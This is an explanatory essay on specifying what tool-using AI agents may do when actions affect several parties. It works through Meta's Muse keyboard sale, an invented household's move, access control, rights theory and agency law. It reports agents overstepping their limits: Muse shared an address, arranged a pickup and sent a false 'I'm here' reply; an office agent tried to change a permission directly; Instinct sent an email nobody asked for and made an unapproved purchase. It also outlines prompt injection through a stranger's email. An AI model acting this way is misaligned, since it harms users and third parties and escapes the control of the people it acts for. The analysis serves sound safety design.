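# Specifying what a tool-using AI agent may do when its actions affect several parties

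## What an agent can do and what it may do

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by calling tools. Besides producing text as a chatbot does, it can read a mailbox, fill in a form, send a message or make a payment, usually through accounts that belong to the person it works for. Those accounts let it do many things that this person never agreed to, and some of its actions affect people who have never heard of it. Specifying an agent's permitted actions means writing down, before it starts, which actions it may take, which it may not, and when it has to stop and ask. The methods come from computer security, which has long dealt with who may open which file, and the questions about who has a say over what come from law and moral philosophy. The hardest cases are single actions that affect several people at once.

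### A keyboard sale

A sale in Toronto in September 2026 illustrates most of the problem. Meta had launched Muse, a personal agent that works across its user's apps, in the United States earlier that month. Matt Robb, a technology YouTuber, let Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings for the day. Without Robb's knowledge, Muse agreed a price with a buyer for a Logitech keyboard, gave him the address of Robb's building and arranged a pickup for that evening. *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) gives the timeline from a screenshot that Robb posted. The buyer arrived at about 9:15pm and sent several messages. At 9:27 he received an automatic reply, "Yep I'm here!", although Robb was not available. He left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse sent him an apology from Robb's account, and Robb found out about the sale late that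 night.

Reports differ on the price. NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* gives a listing price of CA$15, based on the screenshots, while Lautier, in *L'IA Muse de Meta envoie un parfait inconnu chez cet utilisateur*, says Muse accepted CA$10. Mint reports an accepted offer of $600 and mentions, without explanation, an error in the price display. The small sums fit Robb's complaint about a "lowball price" better than $600 does.

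Robb first objected that he had approved none of it. David Singleton, an executive at Meta, answered that in similar reports Muse had always been following direct instructions and asking permission correctly. But according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies*, Robb had given Muse the address as a pickup location and had chosen "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages. After going through the activity with Meta, he learned that this standing permission covered a reply template containing the address. He had assumed that Muse would ask again before it accepted an offer or arranged a visit. Meta's review found "no breach of privacy controls", and Robb says the company intends to make the prompt clearer. SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu* describes the setting in the same way. Why Muse treated a meeting as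 part of the job is less certain. Before the setting came to light, Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* pointed out that screenshots could not show the reason, and that a log or an explanation from Meta would be needed.

If Meta's review is right, the software stayed within its permissions, yet a stranger waited outside a building for twenty-three minutes for a man who did not know the stranger existed. Separating four things that the dispute conflates helps explain how both can be true.

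Access is what the agent's credentials technically let it do. Muse could send messages from Robb's account, and it had his address.

An agent's authority is what its user has validly empowered it to do. Robb and Meta disagree about the authority Robb gave. Meta found that the standing permission covered the messages the agent sent, while Robb thought he had permitted it only to answer enquiries. Arntz (2026), in *Meta's Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller's home*, warns more generally that an agent might treat permission to reply as permission to share sensitive information or commit its user to a meeting.

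The instruction is what the user explicitly asked for. Robb asked Muse to deal with enquiries about a keyboard. Someone who asks a friend to do that would expect the friend to quote the price, and probably to ring before inviting anyone over, but Robb mentioned neither.

Entitlements are what people can claim over a thing or a choice, whether from law, contract, terms of service or ordinary morality. The buyer had some too. He had driven half an hour, by Lautier's account, and he relied on a statement that was false. No box that Robb ticked could have made it acceptable to tell him that the seller was at home. Nor could he reliably tell from the chat which messages a person had written, which is why Robb later proposed that automatic replies carry a "Sent By Muse" label. (The two men cleared things up, SMARTmania adds, and the buyer came back and bought something else.)

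The four also differ in other settings. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, the product developer Vivek Vuppala recalls testing an office assistant whose job was to file requests for access to company data. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was away and that the deadline was tomorrow. Instead of filing a request, the agent tried to change the permission directly, though no one had attacked it or told it to do this. Vuppala argues that neither a sign-in, which shows who is asking, nor what the user says, which shows what they want, establishes what the agent may do about it.

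### Tools, credentials and accounts

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as AI models that act on computer systems for a user by calling tools in a loop. The user states a task in ordinary language. The model picks a tool, the surrounding software runs it and returns the result, and the model picks again.

A tool call is one such request with its arguments, for example pay(€40, electricity company). *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines it broadly, as any request through a model that makes an outside system read, write, compute, transmit or otherwise act on information. The definition includes reading, which matters because an agent can wrong someone just by opening a document. The paper cites a study that found 177,436 agent tools created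 between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. A growing share of them were tools for taking action.

An account is a user's standing with a service, with its own contents, powers and terms. A credential, such as a password, card number or digital token, proves to the service that a request comes from someone entitled to use the account. Hiding the credential from the agent is a sensible precaution. According to Meta, as reported by Techlicious, Muse can log into a site or complete a purchase without seeing the password or payment details. This protects against a leaked password but doesn't limit what the agent does once it is logged in. The keyboard sale, for example, did not require a leak.

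### Ana's move

An invented household illustrates the problem. Ana tells her agent, "Get us ready to move out by 1 March." The agent can use three of her accounts.

- Her mailbox, which among much else holds a payslip belonging to her flatmate Ben.
- A bank account that she holds jointly with Ben. The balance is €6,000, and payments above €500 need both of them.
- Her account on an online marketplace.

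Ana, Ben and Carla also own a sofa in equal thirds. It is worth nothing to Ana, €250 to Ben and €60 to Carla. A buyer, Dina, offers €300 for it.

The instruction leaves out most of its content, including any mention of a payment, a sale or a document. The word "us" includes at least one person who has told the agent nothing. The agent's access also doesn't match who is entitled to what. It can open a payslip that belongs to Ben, and it can list the whole sofa though Ana owns a third of it.

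The people and firms around an agent fall into recurring roles, and the keyboard sale fills the same ones.

| Role | Who that is | Keyboard sale | Ana's move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User | The person on whose behalf the agent acts | Robb | Ana |
| Operator | Whoever deploys the agent and sets its general limits | Meta | The company behind Ana's agent |
| Account provider | Whoever runs an account the agent uses | Meta again, through Facebook | Mail service, bank, marketplace |
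| Person described in data | Someone whose details the agent can read or pass on | Robb, through his address | Ben, through his payslip |
| Counterparty | The other side of a deal | The buyer | Dina |
| Bystander | Someone outside the deal whom it still affects | Other residents of the building | Neighbours on moving day |

An affected party is anyone other than the user whose money, data, property or options an action changes. One person can hold several roles, and some important positions have no row in the table. Ben is a joint account holder, a part-owner of the sofa and the man named on the payslip. Carla is only a part-owner of the sofa. None of the three accounts is in her name, so an agent that looked for affected parties only in the accounts it can log in to would miss her.

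Security researchers usually map the participants differently. Surapani and colleagues arrange them in five layers: human users and data subjects at the top, then the operator, the main agent, any sub-agents it starts, and the services that carry out the calls. The layers record who holds authority and who passed it to whom, which suits the researchers' aim of tracing every action to a person who delegated it. But a scheme that follows authority downwards can trace a call to Ana and still leave out people like Dina, who delegate nothing but are affected by the call.

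### The specification

A specification is a function. It takes an action, the context and the history, and returns one of three answers:

f(action, context, history) ∈ {allow, forbid, ask}

The action is the tool call with its arguments. The context consists of the relevant facts when the call is made, such as whose account it uses and who owns the item for sale. The history is what the agent has already done and the answers people have already given.

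If the agent calls pay(€450, removal firm) on an account that Ana holds alone, the decision might simply be to allow it. On the joint account, the call also spends Ben's money, and the €500 limit applies. Now suppose the removal firm's bill is €900 and the agent has already paid €450 of it that morning. The second call is identical to the first, and each is under the limit, but together they take out a sum that needed both signatures. A function without the history would allow both. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and name bounds on aggregation as one of the two main gaps in current ways of authorising agents, along with enforcement while the agent runs.

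"Ask" is incomplete until it has an addressee. A question to Ana about the sofa produces Ana's answer. It produces nothing about Ben's third.

The function also has to cover calls that nobody foresaw and give the same answer to the same input. A language model guarantees neither. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that if a guard correctly denies unauthorised access 99% of the time, an attacker will look for the other 1%. They doubt that anyone can build provable defences on a component that behaves this way. So the model may propose an action, but the rule for judging that action should be applied outside the model wherever that rule can be made exact.

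A wrong judgement is either a false allow, which permits an action that should be forbidden, or a false deny, which blocks one that should be permitted. Either error can arise because the system departs from its specification or because the specification departs from what the parties are entitled to. Meta's "no breach" statement was about the first cause, but Robb's complaint was about the second.

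In effect the rule for Robb's account returned "allow" for replies to people enquiring on Marketplace. But "send a reply" is one tool call that can perform several quite different acts. A finer function might have treated them like this:

| What the message does | Answer |
| --- | --- |
| Says whether the keyboard is still for sale | allow |
| Accepts an offer | ask Robb |
| Gives out the address | ask Robb |
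| Tells the buyer that Robb is at home | forbid, unless Robb has just confirmed it |

The table is easy to write but hard to enforce, because some part of the system has to recognise when a sentence accepts an offer. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a general form of this problem, in which rules about clicks and keystrokes are brittle, but rules about meaning may not correspond to anything well defined in the software.

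### What computer security already supplies

Five older ideas do much of the work in any specification.

An access control list belongs to a resource and records who may do what with it. The bank's list for the joint account lets Ana and Ben each view the account and pay up to €500 alone. Carla has no entry, so the bank refuses her. The weakness is that if an agent signs in as Ana, the bank cannot tell the agent from her. Vuppala points to OAuth Token Exchange, an existing standard that lets an agent act for a user under its own name, with both identities on record, so the service can tell the agent's calls from the user's.

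A capability is a token that names one resource and carries the right to use it, so whoever holds the token needs no entry on a list. Ana could give her agent a link that can only change the price on the sofa listing, without sharing her password. Vuppala's own design borrows from this. When a user confirms a request, the system records the agent, the user's account, the resource and a single permitted action. This authority can be used only once and expires if unused. Unlike a pure capability system, the design also checks who is presenting the authority.

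Least privilege means that a program gets only the access its present task requires. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a browser agent told to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in the comment box, but have no access to anything else on GitLab or in the user's browser session. A developer can set an ordinary phone app's permissions in advance because the app does a fixed set of things. An agent has no fixed purpose, so nobody knows the right permissions until the user has typed the task, and the next task needs different ones. Commenting on issue 745 is also unusually well defined. "Get us ready to move out" has no obvious smallest set of permissions, and an agent that had to guess one could justify nearly anything, including cancelling the internet contract or emptying the joint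 account for a deposit.

Under denial by default, the system refuses any action that no rule permits. Suppose Ana's agent, reading her mail, finds a link that would cancel a home insurance policy. If no rule mentions insurance, the system won't let the agent click the link. This policy also produces false denies, which are refusals of actions that should have been allowed. They accumulate quickly with an agent, because people use agents to handle matters they did not list in advance. Returning "ask" instead of "forbid" reduces the problem, unless Ana has to answer so many questions that doing the work herself would be just as easy.

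The fifth idea is a warning about the confused deputy, a program with real privileges that someone steers into using them for the wrong party. Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988 with a story about a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run. The compiler had permission to write in a protected directory that held both its usage statistics and the billing records. A user who had no permission to change those records named the billing file as the destination for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it. Every permission was set correctly, but the compiler had no way to distinguish writes made under its own authority from writes made under the user's.

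Agents routinely act as deputies of this kind. Suppose a stranger writes to Ana's mailbox asking for "the latest payslip, for the tenancy reference". The stranger cannot open the mailbox, but the agent can, and if it treats the email as an instruction, it will send Ben's payslip. Security researchers call this prompt injection, where text that the agent was only supposed to read ends up directing it. Surapani and colleagues class it as a variant of the confused deputy, in which the agent acts on content from the lowest layer with the authority of the highest.

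Hardy's compiler acted for a user who had no right to the file. Ana has every right to use her mailbox and instruct her agent, but she can still ask for something she isn't entitled to. If she tells the agent to send Ben's payslip to a letting agency, no outsider has influenced it, and whether it may comply depends on what Ben is entitled to. None of the five ideas was designed to determine that, because they all start from a list, token or rule that someone competent has already drawn up.

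The sofa shows the gap even more clearly. Suppose the marketplace has Ana on its access list, and her agent holds a capability for that one listing, has no other privileges, refuses everything outside its rules, and takes no instructions from strangers. The agent can still accept Dina's €300 offer. An equal split pays each owner €100, which is more than the sofa is worth to Ana or Carla but €150 less than it is worth to Ben. Ben loses his sofa even though the access control worked perfectly. The agent also cannot sell only Ana's share, because Dina is buying the whole sofa. An action is separable when all its effects fall within one party's own domain. It is inseparable when, like this sale, it changes several parties' domains at once and the agent cannot carry it out for one of them alone.

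### The order of the work

Turning Ana's sentence into a usable function takes six steps, and each needs the result of the one before. The first is to list the parties and their rights, including people like Carla who can't be identified from a login. The second is to work out how much authority Ana can pass on, since she cannot authorize the agent to do what she may not do herself, and the bank and the marketplace set their own terms. The third is to determine where personal data such as the payslip may go, and what burdens the move puts on people whom no listed right protects. The fourth step concerns the inseparable actions. Somebody has to choose a way of deciding between Ben, who would rather keep the sofa, and two co-owners who would gain from selling it. The fifth is to write the results as rules that software can enforce, and the sixth is to test those rules on cases where the right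 answer is already known.

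## Listing the parties and their rights

Listing the people in Ana's household is quicker than working out what each of them is entitled to, because the word "right" has several meanings. "Ben has a right over the joint account" is true, but too ambiguous to program. It could mean that Ana must not spend the money on certain things, in which case her agent should refuse those payments. It could mean that Ben may spend some of the money himself, which leaves open what Ana may do. It could mean that a large payment needs Ben's approval, so the agent should ask him. Or it could mean that Ana cannot take his name off the account, so an instruction to remove him should have no effect.

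All four are true here if we add that Ana and Ben have agreed to use the account only for household bills. The bank doesn't know about this agreement and will pay for concert tickets just as it would for electricity.

### Four pairs of positions

The American jurist Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld (1879–1918) separated these meanings. In his scheme, every legal position is a relation between two parties, so each position has a counterpart held by the other party. In *Agent Jurisprudence*, Huhns and Singh restated the scheme for software agents, using a pair called Alice and Bob.

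A claim is something one party can demand of another, and its counterpart is the other party's duty. If Alice has done work for Bob, she has a claim to payment and he has a duty to pay. A claim can also be that someone not do something. Ben's claim that Ana leave his payslip alone is equivalent to Ana's duty to Ben to leave it alone. The duties in the list specify what is forbidden. If Ana owes someone a duty not to do something, her agent should refuse to do it until that person releases her, even if someone else gives permission.

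A privilege is the absence of a duty. Alice has a privilege to read Bob's files if she has no duty to Bob to stay out of them, and Bob then has what Hohfeld called a no-right. (Huhns and Singh call Bob's side an "exposure".) In symbols:

privilege(Alice, Bob, read) = no claim(Bob, Alice, not read)

A privilege permits an action only with respect to a particular person. Alice may be free to read Bob's files as far as Bob is concerned, but still owe a duty not to read them to a client whose details they contain. A privilege also doesn't oblige the person who grants it not to interfere. If Bob lets Alice read his files and promises nothing more, he can still delete them without wronging her.

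Some computer scientists use "right" for something stronger. In the formal language of *Rights and commitment in multi-agent agreements*, by Norman, Sierra and Jennings, an agent that has committed itself to upholding another's right must not remove the conditions for exercising it. Ana and Ben may each pay up to €500 alone from the joint account, so Ana could use up the whole €6,000 in twelve payments. If Ben has only a privilege to spend, he has no grounds for complaint when the money is gone, but if Ana has also committed herself to upholding his right to spend, the twelfth payment wrongs him. Whoever writes the list has to decide whether Ben has only the privilege or also the stronger right.

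A power is the ability to change someone's legal position, and the person whose position can be changed has a liability. As the owner of his files, Bob has the power to give Alice a privilege to read them. He may or may not have the power to take it back. A liability can be to something good, since Alice is "liable" to gain the privilege as well as to lose it. Using a power changes the specification's later results. When Ben approves a €900 payment, the result for that payment changes from "ask" to "allow".

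The list must also record how long such a change lasts. Norman and colleagues distinguish rights that someone can use once, such as an option to buy a quantity of a commodity, from rights that last until someone revokes them, such as a vote. Ben's approval of one payment should be single-use. Matt Robb's "Allow Always" setting in the keyboard sale was a lasting permission, and he had not realised how much it covered.

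A party can have the power to do something without having the privilege to do it. If Ana pays for concert tickets from the joint account, the payment is valid and the seller keeps the money, so she has the power to make it. But she has no privilege to make it with respect to Ben, because she promised him to pay only household bills from that account. An agent that inferred its permissions from which payments succeed would miss the promise.

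An immunity is freedom from another's power, and its counterpart is a disability. Bob owns his files, so Alice cannot take away his privilege of reading them. Immunities also limit who may edit the list. If Ana tells her agent that Ben approves all payments from now on, the agent should leave the list unchanged until it hears this from Ben, because Ana has no power to give Ben's approval.

No complete logic of these positions exists yet. *Understanding Hohfeld and Formalizing Legal Rights* describes their formalisation as still unresolved in various ways, a century after Hohfeld. The categories are still useful as a form for recording who holds each position, against whom, over which action, and from what source.

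### Consent, compensation or neither

Even if the list shows that Ben has a claim, the agent still doesn't know whether it may override the claim by getting his consent, by paying him, or not at all. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) treats this as a separate decision, which a legal system has to make at the same time as it decides who is entitled to what. The paper describes three kinds of protection.

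Under a property rule, anyone who wants an entitlement must buy it from the holder at a price the holder accepts. For an agent, this means asking the holder before acting and treating silence as a refusal.

Under a liability rule, someone may take or destroy an entitlement if they pay an objective value set by an outside body, even if the holder would have asked for more. The agent may therefore act first, but it must record the debt.

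If an entitlement is inalienable, the holder cannot transfer it, even to a willing buyer. Suppose the bank's terms let Ben approve a €900 payment but don't let him share his approval code with anyone. Ana's agent may ask him to approve the payment. If he replies with the code instead, the agent must not use it.

The same thing can have all three protections in different circumstances. In Calabresi and Melamed's example, a property rule protects a house when a neighbour wants to buy it, a liability rule applies when the government takes it for public use, and the owner cannot sell it while drunk or incompetent. So the list needs to include the circumstances in which each protection applies, as well as the thing protected.

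The usual argument for a liability rule, which lets people take things without asking, is that bargaining can fail even when everyone would gain. Calabresi and Melamed imagine a tract of land with 1,000 owners, each of whom values a parcel at $8,000. The 100,000 people of a nearby town would pay $100 each on average to have a park there. The land is therefore worth $8 million to the owners and $10 million to the town. But if enough owners hold out for a share of the extra $2 million, the total price goes above $10 million and the park isn't built. Compulsory purchase at a set price solves this problem, but it may underpay an owner who is sentimentally attached to his land, since nobody can reliably tell him apart from one who is bluffing.

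Economists and lawyers have argued about the choice ever since. *Rethinking Legal Rights* (1986) gives the efficiency argument for liability rules, which is that they let whoever values something most obtain it without negotiating first. *Optional Law in Property* describes later work claiming that some liability rules are better than property rules, and property scholars' reply that property rules should be the default.

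That default looks right for agents. An agent can message Ben in seconds, which makes asking much quicker and easier, though people may still bluff about the price. A liability rule also needs somebody other than the taker to set the price. If Ana's agent values Ben's privacy at €5, opens the payslip and sends him €5, it has set the price itself. The agent should therefore act first and pay later only where a statute, a court, a contract or Ben himself has already fixed the sum, and nobody has fixed one for Ben's share of the sofa.

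Even consent from both sides of a deal may not be enough. One of Calabresi and Melamed's reasons for making some rights inalienable is that a sale can harm third parties. When a landowner sells to a polluter, the neighbours lose, and there may be too many of them to organise a counter-offer. Banning the sale can then be the most efficient solution. An agent that has obtained consent from the buyer and seller hasn't checked whether the sale would harm anyone else.

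### A small breach to prevent a larger one

Suppose Carla keeps boxes worth €2,000 to her in a storage unit. At 4:30pm an email arrives in Ana's mailbox warning that the storage firm will destroy the boxes at 5pm unless someone pays €20, which the firm wrongly claims Carla owes. Ana, Ben and Carla are unreachable. The agent could call pay(€20, storage firm), but only from the joint account, and Carla's storage is not a household bill. Half the money is Ben's, so the payment would take €10 from him in breach of Ana's duty, but it would also prevent a much larger wrong to Carla.

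On the usual reading, the philosopher Robert Nozick would say no. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* explains that his *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) treats rights as side constraints, limits on what each person may do that nobody may violate even to minimise the total number of violations. A may not kill B to stop W from killing three others. Nozick's reason is that only separate people exist, not a "society" that suffers a small loss for a larger gain, so violating one person's rights to protect others uses that person for their benefit. On this view, the agent must not wrong Ben even to stop the storage firm from wronging Carla.

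In a later chapter of the same book, however, Nozick allows some violations without consent if the violator properly compensates the victim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as protection by a liability rule. Ana can easily repay €10, so under this version the agent may pay. The holder's consent is still required where compensation is impossible or very difficult, and the payslip may well be such a case, because Ben cannot make anyone forget his salary. The encyclopedia adds that the chapter fits poorly with the rest of the book and that Nozick returns to the stricter view when he discusses property.

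The economist Amartya Sen proposed a goal-rights system, in which violating a right counts as a bad outcome to weigh against others. Gotoh's *A Coherent Goals-Rights System in the Light of Political Liberalism* describes it as a way to balance different kinds of value by weighting them. Money is a crude stand-in for those weights, but it shows how the method works. If p is the probability that paying saves the boxes, the payment counts as a €10 violation and prevents an expected €2,000 × p of violation. Weighing therefore favours paying whenever p is above 0.5%.

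That number is worrying, because a demand for €20 by email with half an hour's notice looks like a scam. An agent that weighed harms this way would pay even if it thought the email was 99% likely to be fake, and a fraudster could raise the stakes by describing more valuable boxes. If violations the agent commits were given a hundred times the weight, it would pay only if it thought the email was at least 50% likely to be genuine, but someone would have to justify that weight. Gotoh argues that the rules for balancing should be public and should ultimately rest on the reasonable judgments of the people they govern, but weights that a model makes up on the spot meet neither condition.

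A threshold view keeps the constraint until the stakes reach a set level. Nozick left open whether rights could be overridden to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) argues that he slides between saying that rights resist trade-offs "to some extent" and saying that they resist them "entirely". If the separateness of persons supports only the first claim, a threshold is a natural result. The weakness of a threshold is that a small difference in value can change what the agent does. With a threshold of €1,000 and a genuine email, the agent saves boxes worth €1,001 but not boxes worth €999.

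| View | What the agent checks | Email certainly genuine | Email 5% likely to be genuine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Side constraint | Does paying breach a duty? | forbid | forbid |
| Constraint with compensation | Can Ana repay Ben in full? | allow, then repay €10 | allow, then repay €10 |
| Weighing | Is €2,000 × p more than €10? | allow | allow |
| Threshold of €1,000 | Is €2,000 × p at least €1,000? | forbid below it, so allow here | forbid |

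The views disagree only because nobody answered the phone. If Ben had answered, he could have released Ana from her duty, and the agent could have paid. When nobody can be reached, constraints suit an agent that reads strangers' emails, because a stranger can't use a false story to talk it out of them. Someone like Carla will sometimes lose her boxes as a result. To avoid that, people can write an exception in advance that limits the sum and requires the agent to check the story through another channel. The people who write the rule then do the weighing, when they have time to think.

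### Where entitlements come from

The rights in Ana's household come from several sources. Law governs co-ownership of the sofa. An agreement restricts the joint account to household bills. The bank's terms set the €500 limit, and the marketplace's terms govern listings. Custom among flatmates requires some warning before anyone removes furniture. Morality forbids lying to Dina about the sofa's condition, even where no law would punish it.

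People have long disputed whether morality belongs on the list. Jeremy Bentham called rights without legislation "nonsense upon stilts" (*Rights as Aspirations*, The Wilson Quarterly). Sen (2004), in *Elements of a Theory of Human Rights*, defends such rights as ethical demands but acknowledges that many philosophers and legal theorists find their foundations soft. MacDonald (2026), in *Contextualising Hohfeld’s Analysis of Rights*, argues that Hohfeld's scheme needs certain institutions to be fully operative. If so, custom and morality can supply duties more easily than powers. For example, it is fairly clear that Ana should warn her flatmates, but no office records whether Carla has waived the warning. A cautious list would let moral and customary entries produce "forbid" or "ask", but never a new permission over someone else's property.

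Many apparent disagreements between sources disappear once the list shows who owes what to whom. For example, the marketplace's terms let Ana list a sofa, but as a co-owner she cannot sell the whole of it alone. These rules are consistent because the marketplace's permission does not release her from her duties to Ben or Carla. An agent should allow an action only if every affected party with a claim against it has released that claim.

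Two sources really conflict when one requires what the other forbids. Suppose Ana has promised Ben to keep some documents private, including the payslip, and a court orders her to produce them. The order normally prevails, because a private promise cannot override mandatory law. Between Ana and Ben, their agreement normally prevails over custom, which covers what the agreement does not. Terms of service are a contract between a user and a provider, so Ana cannot give up Carla's rights by accepting them.

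Sometimes no ranking helps, as when Ana promises Ben that she will keep the sofa and promises Carla that she will get rid of it. *Contrary-to-Duty Rights* (Dong, van der Torre and Yu, 2025) excludes such cases from its formal model, in which nobody can face two contradictory claims. People in real households can face them, and Sen and the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that even reasonable-looking rights can clash with one another or with what everyone prefers. The agent should then ask someone who can release Ana from one of the duties, since she cannot release herself.

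### What is owed after a breach

If the agent pays the €20 anyway, Ana still has the duty to Ben that she has broken, and she may now have new ones. Logicians call duties that arise from failing in an earlier duty contrary-to-duty obligations. Dong and colleagues approach them by asking what the wronged person can now do.

The opening example is rent that is due on the first of the month and still unpaid on the fifth. A lease can deal with this in several ways.

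- The landlord automatically gains a claim to a late fee, and nobody has to do anything to create it.
- The landlord gains only a power. Until he formally recognises a violation, the tenant owes no fee.
- The parties revise the duty, for example by moving the due date to the tenth. The lease continues, and the landlord can no longer treat the original date as missed.
- An exception applies, such as a payroll failure that the lease recognises as force majeure. This disables the landlord's power to impose a sanction.

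The landlord can recognise the breach or the parties can revise the duty, but whichever happens first rules out the other in that case.

What Ana's agent does after the storage payment depends on the arrangement. Under the automatic version, Ana owes Ben €10 at once, and the agent should tell them both. Under the recognition version, she owes nothing until Ben objects, but the agent must not treat his silence as permission to repeat the payment. Under revision, Ana and Ben might extend their agreement to emergencies of up to €50. Ana's agent can propose this change but cannot accept it on Ben's behalf.

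Dong and colleagues also describe how an agent might choose between recognising, revising and waiting. In their main example, a municipality pays a contractor late for renovating a park. The contractor's agent gives each reason one weight for how far it justifies an act and another for how far it requires one. The reasons for a 30-day extension have a total justifying weight of 5, which exceeds the requiring weight of 3 for claiming compensation, so the extension is permissible. Their requiring weight of 4 also exceeds the justifying weight of 3 for claiming compensation, which makes the extension mandatory in that comparison. Lowering the requiring weight for the municipality's reputation by one point would be enough to let the contractor choose either. Dong and colleagues chose the weights for illustration and leave the formal semantics to future work.

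A remedy is also different from a price. Under a liability rule, Ana may take something if she pays for it. If she breaches a property rule, she may owe the same sum, but the act was forbidden and will be forbidden next time. An agent that learned only from the amounts owed would assume it may override any right by paying.

The specification also needs an addition to handle remedies. The function takes an action, its context and the history and returns allow, forbid or ask, but it only applies to actions that the model proposes. It can allow a €10 repayment to Ben but cannot make the model propose it. So the system also has to keep a list of outstanding duties that records who is owed each duty and its source.

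### The household's positions

The table sets out the main positions, assuming ordinary rules of co-ownership and the agreement on household bills.

| | Joint account | Ben's payslip | Sofa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | Privilege towards the bank to pay up to €500 alone; duty to Ben to pay only household bills; no power to approve larger payments for him | Duty to Ben not to open it or pass it on; no power to permit either | Privilege to use it; power to sell her own third; no power to sell the other two |
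| Ben | The same €500 privilege and the same duty to Ana; claim that she keep to household bills; power to approve or refuse larger payments; immunity against removal by Ana | Claim that the others leave it alone; power to permit a particular use | Privilege to use it; power to sell his own third; immunity against Ana or Carla selling it |
| Carla | No privilege to pay from it | Duty to Ben not to open it or pass it on | The same position as Ben |
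| Marketplace | None | None | Power under its terms to remove Ana's listing; claim that she list only what she may sell; no power over ownership |

The agent may clearly pay a €60 electricity bill from the joint account. It must not open the payslip without Ben's permission, so it has to ask him. Whether it may pay a removal firm €450 is less clear, because Ana and Ben never said whether moving costs count as a household bill. Hohfeld's categories help locate this uncertainty, but only Ana and Ben can say what they meant.

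The table also omits the bank and Dina. The bank needs a row for its power to refuse payments, and Dina needs one because her offer has given Ana the power to accept it. If the agent accepts the €300 for Ana, she may be bound to deliver the whole sofa, and Dina would have a claim against her. Ana could not perform that duty without Ben's and Carla's consent, because she has no power to sell their thirds.

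## Deriving the agent's authority from the user's

Ana's agent gets its authority from Ana, so it can't have more than she does. She may pay €450 from the joint account without Ben, but not €900, and the same limits apply to anyone she asks to pay for her, whether a cousin, an accountant or an AI agent. Otherwise people could acquire their flatmates' rights by having someone else act for them.

In practice the agent should have much less authority than Ana. She has asked for help with a move, which gives the agent no reason to do most of what she could do with her mailbox or her money. The company behind the agent also adds its own restrictions.

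### Three limits at once

The agent has authority for an action only if the action belongs to three sets:

authority = user's entitlement ∩ task ∩ operator's limits

The sign ∩ means intersection, the actions that all the sets have in common. Each term can therefore remove actions but not add any. If the operator allows payments of up to €2,000 but Ana's own limit on the joint account is €500, the agent can pay at most €500.

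The user's entitlement covers everything Ana may do through someone else. It excludes buying concert tickets with money from the joint account, because of her promise to Ben. It also excludes acts she must perform in person, such as entering an approval code that the bank forbids her to share. Without this limit, Ana's instruction would be enough to authorize any action, and the agent would forward Ben's payslip as soon as she asked.

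The task covers what the user has asked for, including the steps that the request implies. Without this limit, the agent could do anything that Ana could do. Katie Jacobs Stanton, the founder of Moxxie Ventures, had connected her email to a personal assistant called Instinct. In August 2026, she reported that it had sent an email from her account without checking with her first (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1674*, 2026). The email was innocuous and Stanton was entitled to send it, but she hadn't asked the assistant to. She disconnected the assistant from her email, and the operator later said it had made changes to prevent some actions.

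The operator's limits apply to all its users, and might require a person to approve every purchase. Leaving them out would remove a safeguard against the agent's mistakes, and a badly drawn limit has a similar effect. Mint's *Personal AI agents are great* describes another Instinct user, Annica Benning, who had returned a swimsuit and asked the agent for alternatives from the same site. The agent sent her a link to approve its choice. She says she never approved it, but she received confirmation that she had bought a bikini. According to her, the approval step applied to credit cards, but the agent had paid with store credit.

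If she is right, the operator's rule covered a means of payment when it should have covered purchases. The purchase also fell outside the task, since Benning had asked only to see swimsuits. A system that separately checked the order against the task could have stopped it despite the gap in the rule.

### Steps the instruction leaves out

Ana's instruction doesn't mention a van, so somebody has to decide whether hiring one is part of the task. Courts have long made similar decisions about human agents. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) compares the legal rules with the way computer scientists think about software agents. In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, the principal, and under the principal's control. Ana would be the principal here.

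An agent's actual authority has two parts. Express authority comes from what the principal says, and implied authority covers whatever else the agent "reasonably understands" to be needed for the job.

Riedl and Desai give the example of someone who tells an agent to send a document by overnight mail, spend at most $100 and make sure it arrives by 10am. The instructions don't name a carrier, so the agent may choose one. UPS costs $95 and the postal service $75. Choosing UPS is probably reasonable if the postal service has been unreliable lately. Spending $150 would exceed the agent's authority, and the agent may have to pay the extra $50.

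The same test settles much of what Ana didn't mention. Asking van firms for quotes is clearly implied, because she needs transport and a quote commits nobody. Hiring a van is probably implied too, but she hasn't indicated a price, so the agent should get her to confirm one. Giving notice on the flat is harder to judge. Being "ready to move out" may assume that somebody gives notice, but Ana may already have done it, or Ben may want to stay. Selling the sofa isn't necessary, since she could leave it behind.

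What the agent already knows also affects its authority. Benning let Instinct handle her dinner reservations on a trip to New York, and it booked a table for an evening when she had other plans, even though it had information about those plans. A human assistant with the same information could hardly claim to have reasonably understood that she wanted the table, even with general permission to make bookings. The restaurant agreed to waive a no-show fee of $50 a head.

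In doubtful cases, it helps to consider whether anyone can undo the action. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) recommends stricter controls for irreversible tasks, such as making a financial trade, deleting a database or sending an email to an outsider. Drafting an email needs less control because nothing has been sent. But if the agent had to ask Ana before every irreversible step, it would have to ask before requesting each quote. A more practical rule is to ask when the instruction doesn't cover the action and a mistake would be both serious and hard to reverse. Stanton's reaction to a harmless email suggests that some users would still prefer the stricter rule.

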